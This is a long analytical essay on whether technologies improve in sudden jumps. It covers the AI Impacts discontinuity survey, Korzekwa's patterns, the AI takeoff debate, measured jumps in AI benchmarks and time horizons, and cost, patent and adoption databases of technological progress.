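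A failure to find a discontinuity is weaker evidence than finding one. Grace said on AXRP that it is hard to rule out a discontinuity of any kind, because an invention that caused no jump in one metric may have caused one in a related metric. The first telegraph cable, for example, took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. A researcher measuring how fast long letters arrived would have missed one of the largest jumps in the survey.

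### Where the jumps occurred

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they measured. A *feature* metric measures a desirable quality that falls well short of the technology's whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. A *performance* metric comes close to measuring that purpose, such as cotton cleaned per person per day.

| Type of metric | Trends | Share with a discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend |
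|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 81% | 4.6 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 33% | 0.3 |
| All others | 8 | 13% | 0.6 |

Features of products account for 73 of the 88 discontinuities. One likely reason is that a determined builder can improve a single feature by sacrificing others. The German army got its Paris Gun to shoot about 25 miles into the air, roughly two and a half times the previous record, by accepting a small payload and only enough accuracy to hit a city. It is harder to improve a technology's overall value this way. The survey includes only three metrics of overall value, all hard to measure, and found no discontinuities in them. Features are also easier to measure than overall value, so some of the difference may come from which trends researchers were able to study.

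Grace also counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. After the Fairey Delta 2, for example, the annual increase in the airspeed record went from 16 miles an hour to 129. If the relationship is real, a jump is a warning that more fast progress is coming. Grace describes the count as a quick observation that needs checking.

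Part of the relationship is probably built into the method. Suppose a trend rising by 2 units a year switches to 30 units a year. The first annual reading after the switch contains 15 years of progress at the old rate, so it counts as a 14-year discontinuity, even though only the speed changed. AI Impacts generally accepted a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row, which would count some changes of speed as two discontinuities. A jump also doesn't always lead to more progress. After a century of pyramid building, nobody built a taller structure for nearly four thousand years.

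Most of the discontinuities happened after 1800, which could reflect better records as much as faster progress. They have not obviously become more frequent since then. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps of any size, seven occurred by 1960.

### A loose upper bound that was higher than expected

The survey's rates are only a loose upper bound because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. A comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes the selection process. Someone had to suggest a technology as a possible jump, and it had to look promising after some brief research before anyone collected data and did the calculations. Of these strong candidates, 32% turned out to have a large, robust jump. If, say, one technology in ten would make a strong candidate and the rest never jump, the rate among all technologies would be about 3%.

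The same post gives a figure between the two, 8%. This is based on a guess that a third of the 12 big jumps on its list of 50 technologies would prove large and robust on closer inspection.

The bound could be too high or too low. The data for some trends cover only a short period, so those trends may have jumped before or after it. AI Impacts also has about fifty suggestions that it has not fully examined. When AXRP's host asked Grace how many of these would be discontinuous, she was unsure but guessed that the share might be similar to that among the trends already checked.

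Despite this selection, Grace came away thinking that jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, had described the base rate as extremely low when the group had verified only about five examples. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Grace explains that she had read too much into the shortage of good suggestions. Better ones came in later, and the researchers found many discontinuities where they had not been looking for them.

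Grace's change of mind is compatible with the caveat. The true rate could be 3%, since 32% is an upper bound, but the survey found ten clear cases where the group had once known of two, which makes it hard to maintain that such jumps almost never happen. The list of ten looks fairly secure. She expects many small errors in the data but would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three events. The survey supports treating a large jump in AI as a possibility that needs a specific argument, but not an extraordinary one. Only two of the 38 trends, chess and image recognition, concern AI, so how AI's own record compares is a separate question.

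### Korzekwa's four patterns

Rick Korzekwa, another of the survey's main authors, later asked what the arrival of a major technology usually looks like. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), he left out record-breaking ships and buildings because many of them appeared when somebody with enough money decided to build one. He describes four patterns among the remaining advances.

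The first version of a technology is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save its first patient. Korzekwa thinks this happens because inventors concentrate on the one or two qualities a milestone requires and neglect everything else. Nuclear weapons are his clearest exception. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly from extremely scarce material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

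Improvement tends to speed up after the first version of a technology, because a crude first version leaves plenty of easy improvements to make. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50, and aircraft then doubled theirs twice in less than 40. Computer hardware, however, improved smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology.

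The third pattern is that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the famous one. Two other industrial processes for fixing nitrogen preceded the Haber process, which is often credited with feeding the modern world. Korzekwa admits that this pattern may arise simply because technology in general was accelerating for most of the period his examples come from.

Finally, experts tend to disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. The team behind the first Atlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires, and that dispute eventually led to the cable's failure.

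Korzekwa did not test these patterns statistically, and he thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. If AI follows them, an important new capability will first appear in a system that works badly, then improve very quickly. A multibillion-dollar government effort might skip the weak early stage, as the Manhattan Project did.

One reader of the post objected that the sample came largely from the search for jumps, so its lessons may not apply to technologies that developed gradually, such as computers, guns and mobile phones. Korzekwa basically agreed, and added that AI may never have a clear "first version". The same reader suggested that AI might resemble big ships more than lasers, with progress coming mostly from scaling up what already exists. Korzekwa thought this possible but unlikely, because the AI capabilities that worry people are much more valuable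 than tall buildings and so give developers a stronger reason to keep up with what the technology allows.

Another reader rejected Korzekwa's account of the bomb, arguing that physics and the difficulty of obtaining fissile material ruled out a weak prototype, and that even the crude device dropped on Hiroshima was far more powerful than any conventional bomb. Korzekwa replied that the laser's physical advantage over earlier lamps was at least as large. The first laser was still of little use, because its builders could afford to try again, whereas the Hiroshima bomb contained something like a billion dollars' worth of uranium. The laser example supports his case, but it is only a single comparison between two technologies.

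The same critic also argued more generally that anyone who can choose the metric and the time window can make any technology's progress look smooth. This is a fair criticism of attempts to explain away a jump after the event. It applies less to the survey's count of jumps, because AI Impacts was looking for metrics that would show jumps, so its choices probably raised the count. The critic proposed starting from physics instead. In the early twentieth century, physicists could have used measurements of atomic masses, but not charts of conventional explosives, to work out how much energy fission would release.

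A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* questioned whether it matters at all that a trend is smooth if only a few specialists are watching it. The gradual growth in the size of European ships, for example, did not help the Aztecs.

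## Measuring jumps in AI progress against the historical survey

AI Impacts surveyed old technologies to inform a dispute about whether very capable AI will arrive in a sudden leap or through a steep but continuous climb. A climb would give people weaker systems to learn from before the most powerful ones arrive, but a leap might not.

### What each side takes from history

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that AI progress will be gradual. He reasons that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will probably build it first, and a slightly worse AGI would already transform the world. As a test, he predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, but doubling in four years means growth of 19%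 a year, and the world economy now grows by about 3%.

Christiano uses the historical record as a base rate, and he doesn't think it rules out a jump in AI progress. Like Korzekwa, he regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the pattern of crude first versions. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

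Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses single cases to show how a leap could happen. Human brains are modified ape brains, yet only humans built cities. A pile of uranium releases little energy until each fission triggers, on average, slightly more than one other, and an AI that can improve itself may have a similar threshold. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select apes for their technology, whereas AI developers aim for useful abilities from the start.

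Yudkowsky also thinks a smooth graph is little reassurance, because people may find out only afterwards which quantity they should have been plotting. Aeroplanes improved for sixteen years before they could affect the transatlantic speed record, which fits both accounts. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether weak AI systems will be useful enough to change the world before strong ones exist.

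### Chess and AlexNet

The survey's two AI trends give Christiano weak support. The first is the rating of the best chess program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which had no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. Chess ratings are unusually good for measuring jumps because a given gap always predicts the same average score. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, whether both are beginners or champions.

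The second trend is the error rate in ImageNet, a yearly image-recognition contest. The neural network AlexNet won in 2012, which led many researchers to take up deep learning. The best error rate was about 28% in 2010, 26% in 2011 and 16% with AlexNet. At the earlier rate of two percentage points a year, AlexNet's ten-point gain would have taken five years instead of one, so it came about four years early. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, and neither gave a jump of more than ten years.

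But the earlier trend consists of a single year's improvement. If the 2011 winner had scored 27%, the old rate would have been one point a year and AlexNet would have been ten years early. A change of one percentage point in one contest would therefore have moved the finding from "no discontinuity" to the edge of a moderate one.

### Why fast trends hardly ever jump ten years

Measuring jumps in years has a more general problem. If a quantity doubles every *d* years, then *Y* years of progress multiply it by 2^(*Y*/*d*), so a jump of *Y* years has to beat the trend by that factor, which is enormous when the trend is fast.

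| Trend | Doubling time | Improvement needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive power by weight, before 1945 | about 630 years | 1% |
| Capacity of the largest British warships | about 160 years | 4% |
| Book production before the printing press | 104 years | 7% |
| Any trend that doubles every two years | 2 years | 32-fold |
| AI time horizon, 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 145,000-fold |
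| AI time horizon, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-billion-fold |

The *time horizon* in the last two rows is a measure from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours. To be ten years ahead of that trend, the next model would have to complete tasks that would take a person about 33 million years of continuous work.

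The atomic bomb increased explosive power per unit of weight by roughly eleven doublings. Eleven doublings take 40 months on METR's trend, so a proportionally equal leap in AI would count as a little over three years of progress, too small to appear even among the survey's moderate discontinuities.

The lack of ten-year jumps in AI is very weak evidence against sudden progress, and the survey's frequencies can't be applied directly to metrics that move as fast as AI's. Measuring a jump in years still shows how much preparation time it takes away, but for a fast trend it makes more sense to count months and compare them with the trend's own pace and usual scatter.

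A trend can speed up without a jump, so a change of slope needs a separate check. The survey's land speed records show no jump of more than ten years' progress when all the records are treated as one linear trend, but the rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year soon after the first jet-propelled car.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that puts AI systems into unfamiliar environments, had perhaps the most dramatic rise of 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

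That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The adapted set-up alone raised Astra's score by almost 30 points, so only the standard scores should go on the same graph as those from March.

A rise from 1% to 79% is still enormous, but percentage scores make progress look more sudden than it is. They barely move while a test is far too hard, climb quickly once some of it becomes doable, and flatten near the top. If the odds of success had grown by the same factor every month from March to November, the score would have risen from 1% to only 16% in the first four months and then to 79% in the next four.

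The low start also reflects how people choose tests. Benchmark makers prefer tests that humans can solve and current AI can't to tests that AI has already half solved. This selection on the outcome ensures that the graph starts near zero. The progress is real, but without earlier scores there is no previous trend to compare it with.

### Seven months early at breaking into software

Claude Mythos Preview is a stronger candidate for a jump. Anthropic released the model to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software, and described it as a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this claim by combining about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about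 three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Seven months is about a seventeenth of the survey's ten-year threshold. It is also nearly half the length of the trend, which was only about fifteen months old. The whole interval is above zero, so this looks like a real but modest jump.

The index mostly measures how well a model exploits a known flaw. Finding new flaws is a different skill, and the evidence for a jump in that skill is much weaker. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily checked networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

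The choice of benchmarks can also hide a jump. Some sceptics said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, and on several tests it was barely better, because both models were close to the maximum score. Other sceptics were looking at results from an earlier, weaker version. The gap became clear when testers ran the released version on harder benchmarks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the step was no break in the trend, given the time that had passed and the model's greater size, though he considers the renewed ability to build larger models a break in itself. His account would help explain the jump, and perhaps help forecast the next one,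 but Mythos Preview would still be seven months early.

### A steeper slope

The strongest evidence of a change in AI progress concerns its rate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that the time horizon historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt saw no very large jumps during this period. The latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

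Single models are much harder to judge. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports that the longest time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve in the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. At the 2025 rate, that increase would have taken five and a half months, so Opus 4.6 was about three months early. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the low end it would have hardly improved on Opus 4.5.

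Such intervals are wide because the test had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range of one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 were. An expanded version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that people had been timed on only five of them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, and possibly by as much as 60%. At the current pace, those corrections equal about two and five months of progress, as much as many of the jumps people argue about.

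The slope is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but an error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor moves the whole line up without changing its slope. The analysis could not test whether METR timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, an error that might matter more.

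Equal gains in time horizon may also not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This probably made progress look too fast while models' time horizons were between two and 30 minutes, but it can't easily explain a speed-up that continued beyond 30 minutes.

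Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so nobody can say how big any leap was. This is a serious problem for claims that AI has become "twice as capable". It is less of a problem for claims about when models reached a given level, since the order in which they reached it doesn't depend on the units, although projecting a trend forward still does.

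Comparing several metrics gives some protection against being misled by any one of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four metrics and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the metrics: the time horizon, a mathematics index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The curve that did best overall jumped once when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and then rose two to three times as steeply as before. Other upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so the change may have been more gradual.

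The fourth metric, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three metrics focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. The speed-up may be smaller in other fields.

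Company data gives some reason to think that benchmarks overstate the length of real tasks AI can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. Real tasks are messier, and some may be impossible, which would shorten the measured horizon. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour benchmark horizon as 27 hours of ordinary office work.

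One explanation of the faster slope comes from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which models progress as the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and the reasoning added to it, and suggests that growth will level off unless new breakthroughs arrive. The paper appeared in February, and by November the time horizon was still doubling, faster than before.

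### Which models are on the graph

Whether progress looks like a jump or a faster trend can also depend on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. Including the company's unreleased models makes the change look like a faster trend instead.

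METR had access to those models. By Mowshowitz's account, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to research. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment.

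If AI progress doubled in speed at only one company, outsiders would find it hard to detect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested detection on artificial data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. Analysts could detect the change 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

Updating the baseline too often could also hide an acceleration. Progress that speeds up by 3% a month will double its pace in two years, but it will look normal to someone who compares each month only with the one before. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore recommends measuring against a fixed period. The choice of baseline matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress.

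A steepening trend with small jumps is closer to what Christiano expected than to a sudden leap. His test concerns world output, though, so no benchmark can settle it. Yudkowsky's threshold concerns AI that improves AI, and if METR is right, that process has begun to affect the slope of the trend. The historical survey provides no base rate for where that process leads, because it covers technologies such as ships and explosives, which did not help design their successors.

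## Databases of how fast technologies improve

AI Impacts collected its 38 trends while looking for sudden jumps, so they are a poor guide to how an ordinary technology improves. Two kinds of database, neither compiled to find jumps, come closer to a broad sample. One records what products cost from year to year. The other groups patents by technology and estimates how fast each technology improves.

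### Wright's law and Moore's law

The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database holds yearly figures for products ranging from transistors to beer. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used 62 technologies from it to test competing laws of progress. Each technology needed at least ten consecutive years of data on production and on cost or price, measured in a unit whose meaning stayed the same over time, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Beyond these requirements, the researchers used whatever data they could find.

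The two main contenders were:

Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is time in years, x is the total number of units ever made, and B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies. Moore's law extends Gordon Moore's forecast about computer chips to technology in general, and treats progress as depending only on time. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 paper on the cost of aeroplanes, costs fall with experience, and each doubling of total output cuts them by the same percentage, about 19% if w is 0.3.

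Nagy and colleagues compared the laws by *hindcasting*. They picked a past year, fitted each law to the data before it, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible year gave 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The typical error was a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty, and it varied far more between technologies than between laws. A law that combined time and output fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it.

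Wright's law and Moore's law nearly tie because output grew roughly exponentially in almost every series. If total output grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with m = wg, so the data can't separate the two. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

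The difference between Wright's law and Moore's law matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. If production suddenly grew faster, Nagy and colleagues point out, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but not under Moore's. Wartime production is a better test of the two laws because output surged. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War that attributes falling costs about equally to accumulated output and the passage of time.

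### A forecast with an error band

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with 66 technologies, mostly from the same database, and treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the log of the cost, μ is its average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Nagy and colleagues had fitted a fixed trend line, to which costs return after a shock. In a random walk, each year starts from the previous year's cost, so the effect of a shock persists.

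To forecast τ years ahead, one adds μτ to today's log cost. The variance of the error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is now the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from shocks that pile up. The second comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, which matters more every year and becomes the larger problem once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

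Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 hindcasts of up to twenty years, each based on only five past yearly changes. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Shocks tend to persist, so a good year often follows another good year. A persistence parameter of 0.63 accounts for the larger errors, but Farmer and Lafond chose that value to match them. Estimates from the individual series average about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. The model is probably better for setting error bands than for describing how technologies improve.

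Solar modules show how it works. They cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, with a drift of −0.10 a year, a K of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes to learn from. For 2030, 17 years ahead:

Central forecast: 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15

Variance without persistence: 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) ≈ 0.58

Variance with persistence: about 1.07, a standard deviation of 1.03

95% band: 0.15 × e^(±1.96 × 1.03) ≈ $0.02 to $1.13

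The forecast band is so wide that it includes the 2013 price, and Farmer and Lafond put the chance of no fall at about 5%. The forecast is imprecise, but experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Before running their tests, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen. Among them were crude oil and maize, as well as nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but the remaining 53 can't be used to judge how likely a technology is to improve, because they were selected for having improved.

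Among those 53, the median cost fell by about 7% a year. The costs of transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing fell by about 30% a year or more, and no other cost fell by more than about 12%. The mix of products is also odd, since 39 of the 53 are chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data stops abruptly because it comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

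### Why the cost data can't rule out jumps

Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line is K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement, where K is the size of a typical shock, so a typical shock is worth roughly one year of progress. A jump worth ten years of progress would be about ten times the typical shock, which is practically impossible if shocks follow a normal distribution. Farmer and Lafond looked for but found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts. Yet about half of AI Impacts' trends had a jump of ten years or more.

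Part of the explanation must be that AI Impacts was looking for jumps, but there is also too little cost data to settle the matter. The 53 series add up to about a thousand years of records. At AI Impacts' rate of 0.1% per trend per year, the expected number of large, robust jumps would be about one, and the chance of seeing none would be more than a third.

The database's entry rules also exclude the cases where a jump is most likely. A technology must have sold for ten years in an unchanging unit, which rules out the first atomic bomb, the first flight across the Atlantic, and every product that failed within a decade. The cost data are therefore good evidence that established products seldom make such jumps, but weak evidence about new products.

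### Estimating improvement from patents

Measuring a technology's improvement directly requires decades of performance records, which hardly anyone has kept in software and clinical medicine. According to Singh and colleagues, the directly measured technologies cover less than 15% of US patents. They used about 5.1 million patents granted between 1976 and 2015 to estimate improvement rates for the rest.

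They first sorted the patents into *domains*, each meant to contain inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. The American patent office classified patents under two systems, its own and an international one, and a domain consists of patents that share a class in both. For example, the American and international classes for combustion engines have 20,437 patents in common, counting each patent only in its largest overlap. The classes for image projectors and electrical switchboards have two in common, fewer than the nine or so expected by chance, so that pair doesn't count as a domain. The method left 1,757 domains with at least a hundred patents each, covering 97% of the patents.

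The next step uses patents' citations of earlier patents to measure how *central* each patent is, meaning how many chains of citations run through it. Older patents and patents in some fields have more citations, so Singh and colleagues compared the real network with a thousand shuffled versions that kept those differences. They then ranked each patent by centrality, from 0 to 1, against others granted in the same year.

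Finally, they related average centrality, X, to the improvement rates of 30 technologies with measured performance. Leaving out a small correction for the use of logarithms, the fitted equation is

ln k = 6.22X − 4.97

where k is the yearly rate of improvement. Raising X by 0.1 multiplies the estimated rate by almost 1.9. The logic is that fast-improving technologies tend to borrow from, and contribute to, many others. In earlier work on the same 30 technologies, a closely related measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the log of the measured rate, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

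| Domain | Estimated yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment (slowest) | 1.9% |
| Candles | 2.8% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% |
| Combustion engines | 14.0% |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% |
| Online commerce | 122.8% |
| Network management (fastest) | 228.8% |

Most technologies improve slowly. More than 60% of the domains have improvement rates below 12.5%, and 83% have rates below 25%. A few very fast domains raise the average to 19%. Only 201 domains, or 11%, improve faster than the 36.5% that Singh and colleagues use for Moore's law in computer chips. The twenty fastest domains all involve software.

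These top rates are the least certain part of the survey. The method is based on measured rates for 28 domains and 71 metrics, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), and *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) gives their range as 3.1% to 65% a year. Eleven of the fifty largest patent domains have estimated rates above 65%, which come from extending the fitted equation beyond the measured range, where there are no technologies to check it against.

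The 97% coverage is a share of patents, and many technologies have few or none. Secret processes, such as the dyes in Moser's study of world's fairs, are missing. The hundred-patent minimum also excludes more than 11,000 small overlaps between patent classes, any of which might contain a young technology. A patent stays on the register even if the product fails, so patent data include many failures that the cost database misses. But all 30 technologies used for calibration lasted long enough to be measured for years, so an estimated improvement rate for an abandoned field assumes that the field would have behaved like those survivors.

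### Where AI would rank

Singh and colleagues report improvement rates as exponents, so a technology with rate k becomes e^k times better each year. Their fastest domain, at 228.8%, improves almost tenfold a year. Misreading that figure as ordinary yearly growth would give only a 3.3-fold improvement, which would make AI look much more exceptional than it is. AI's rate on the same scale is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it improves each year.

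Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the contribution of better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, which sellers can't mark up much because anyone can run them, and divided out the falling price of chips. They estimated that better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year. AI chips' performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

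The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which the computing power needed to train a model to a given performance fell two- to sixfold a year, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for tenfold or more. The highest estimate, 60-fold, is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability, and taking the median instead gives 16-fold.

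| Measure of AI progress | Improvement per year | Rate on the patent scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 40% |
| Algorithms for running models | 3-fold | 110% |
| Price of a given benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | 161–230% |
| Training efficiency, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 69–179% |
| Training efficiency, MIRI | 60-fold | 409% |

AI chips are improving about as fast as semiconductors in general. If the price of AI fell fivefold each year, AI would rank 17th among the 1,757 domains, and if it fell tenfold, AI would rank just ahead of the fastest. In the cost data, even a fivefold yearly fall would be almost twice the rate of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies.

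The comparison with the cost data isn't quite fair, because the AI figures hold quality constant and most of the historical ones don't. Televisions became much better as well as cheaper, but the database records only the price of a set. Adjusting for quality would show the older technologies improving faster.

The AI figures also depend heavily on which level of performance is tracked. On a set of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* reports yearly declines from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the milestone. A level that only one expensive model has just reached is bound to get cheaper quickly. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates also use only the models that offered the best performance for their price. Across all models, the decline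 was little more than half as large.

Comparing individual models can give absurd estimates of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training would become 244 million times more compute-efficient in a year. Most of the difference presumably comes from how the two companies work rather than from a month of progress.

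Benchmarks may also exaggerate the savings. Developers often make a cheap model by training it to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

Customers who always want the best model don't see these savings. Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models are larger and reason at greater length. In *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, Du (2026) finds that the price of a token, the small piece of text by which companies bill, halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or 63% and 45% a year on the patent scale. Flagship prices showed almost no exponential trend.

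Wright's law is also hard to separate from Moore's law for algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both save more compute in larger models. The compute used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year over that period, so gains that depended on scale would have looked like gains that came with time. Those gains could slow if companies stopped building larger models.

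These objections and the shaky evidence for the software domains AI would have to beat weaken the claim that AI is improving faster than anything before it. They have much less effect on the claim that AI is improving unusually fast. Even if the 110% rate for algorithms were halved to 55%, it would still exceed Moore's law and fall within the fastest 11% of domains.

Technologies that improve quickly should also improve erratically. If Farmer and Lafond's line extends to a rate of 110%, somewhat beyond their fastest case, the typical yearly shock would equal about nine months of progress. Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. The comparison is rough because hacking ability is not a cost, but a seven-month lead looks like normal variation for a technology improving this quickly.

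## Records of how technologies spread across countries

Costs and patents can show how fast a technology improves, but not how long it takes to reach people or how much they use it. Economists study these questions by comparing countries, since the same invention may reach one country a century before another.

### From yearbooks to a dataset

The main collection is the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset (CHAT), which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn introduced in *The CHAT Dataset* (2009). It covers 104 technologies in 161 countries, with figures ranging from the early nineteenth century to 2003. Most of the numbers come from statistical yearbooks and international agencies. For example, the counts of looms and spindles come from the *International Cotton Bulletin*, and those of surgical operations and medical scanners come from the OECD.

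Each series measures the amount of equipment in a country (such as the tonnage of its sailing ships), the output of a process (such as steel from one type of furnace) or the number of users (such as households with cable television).

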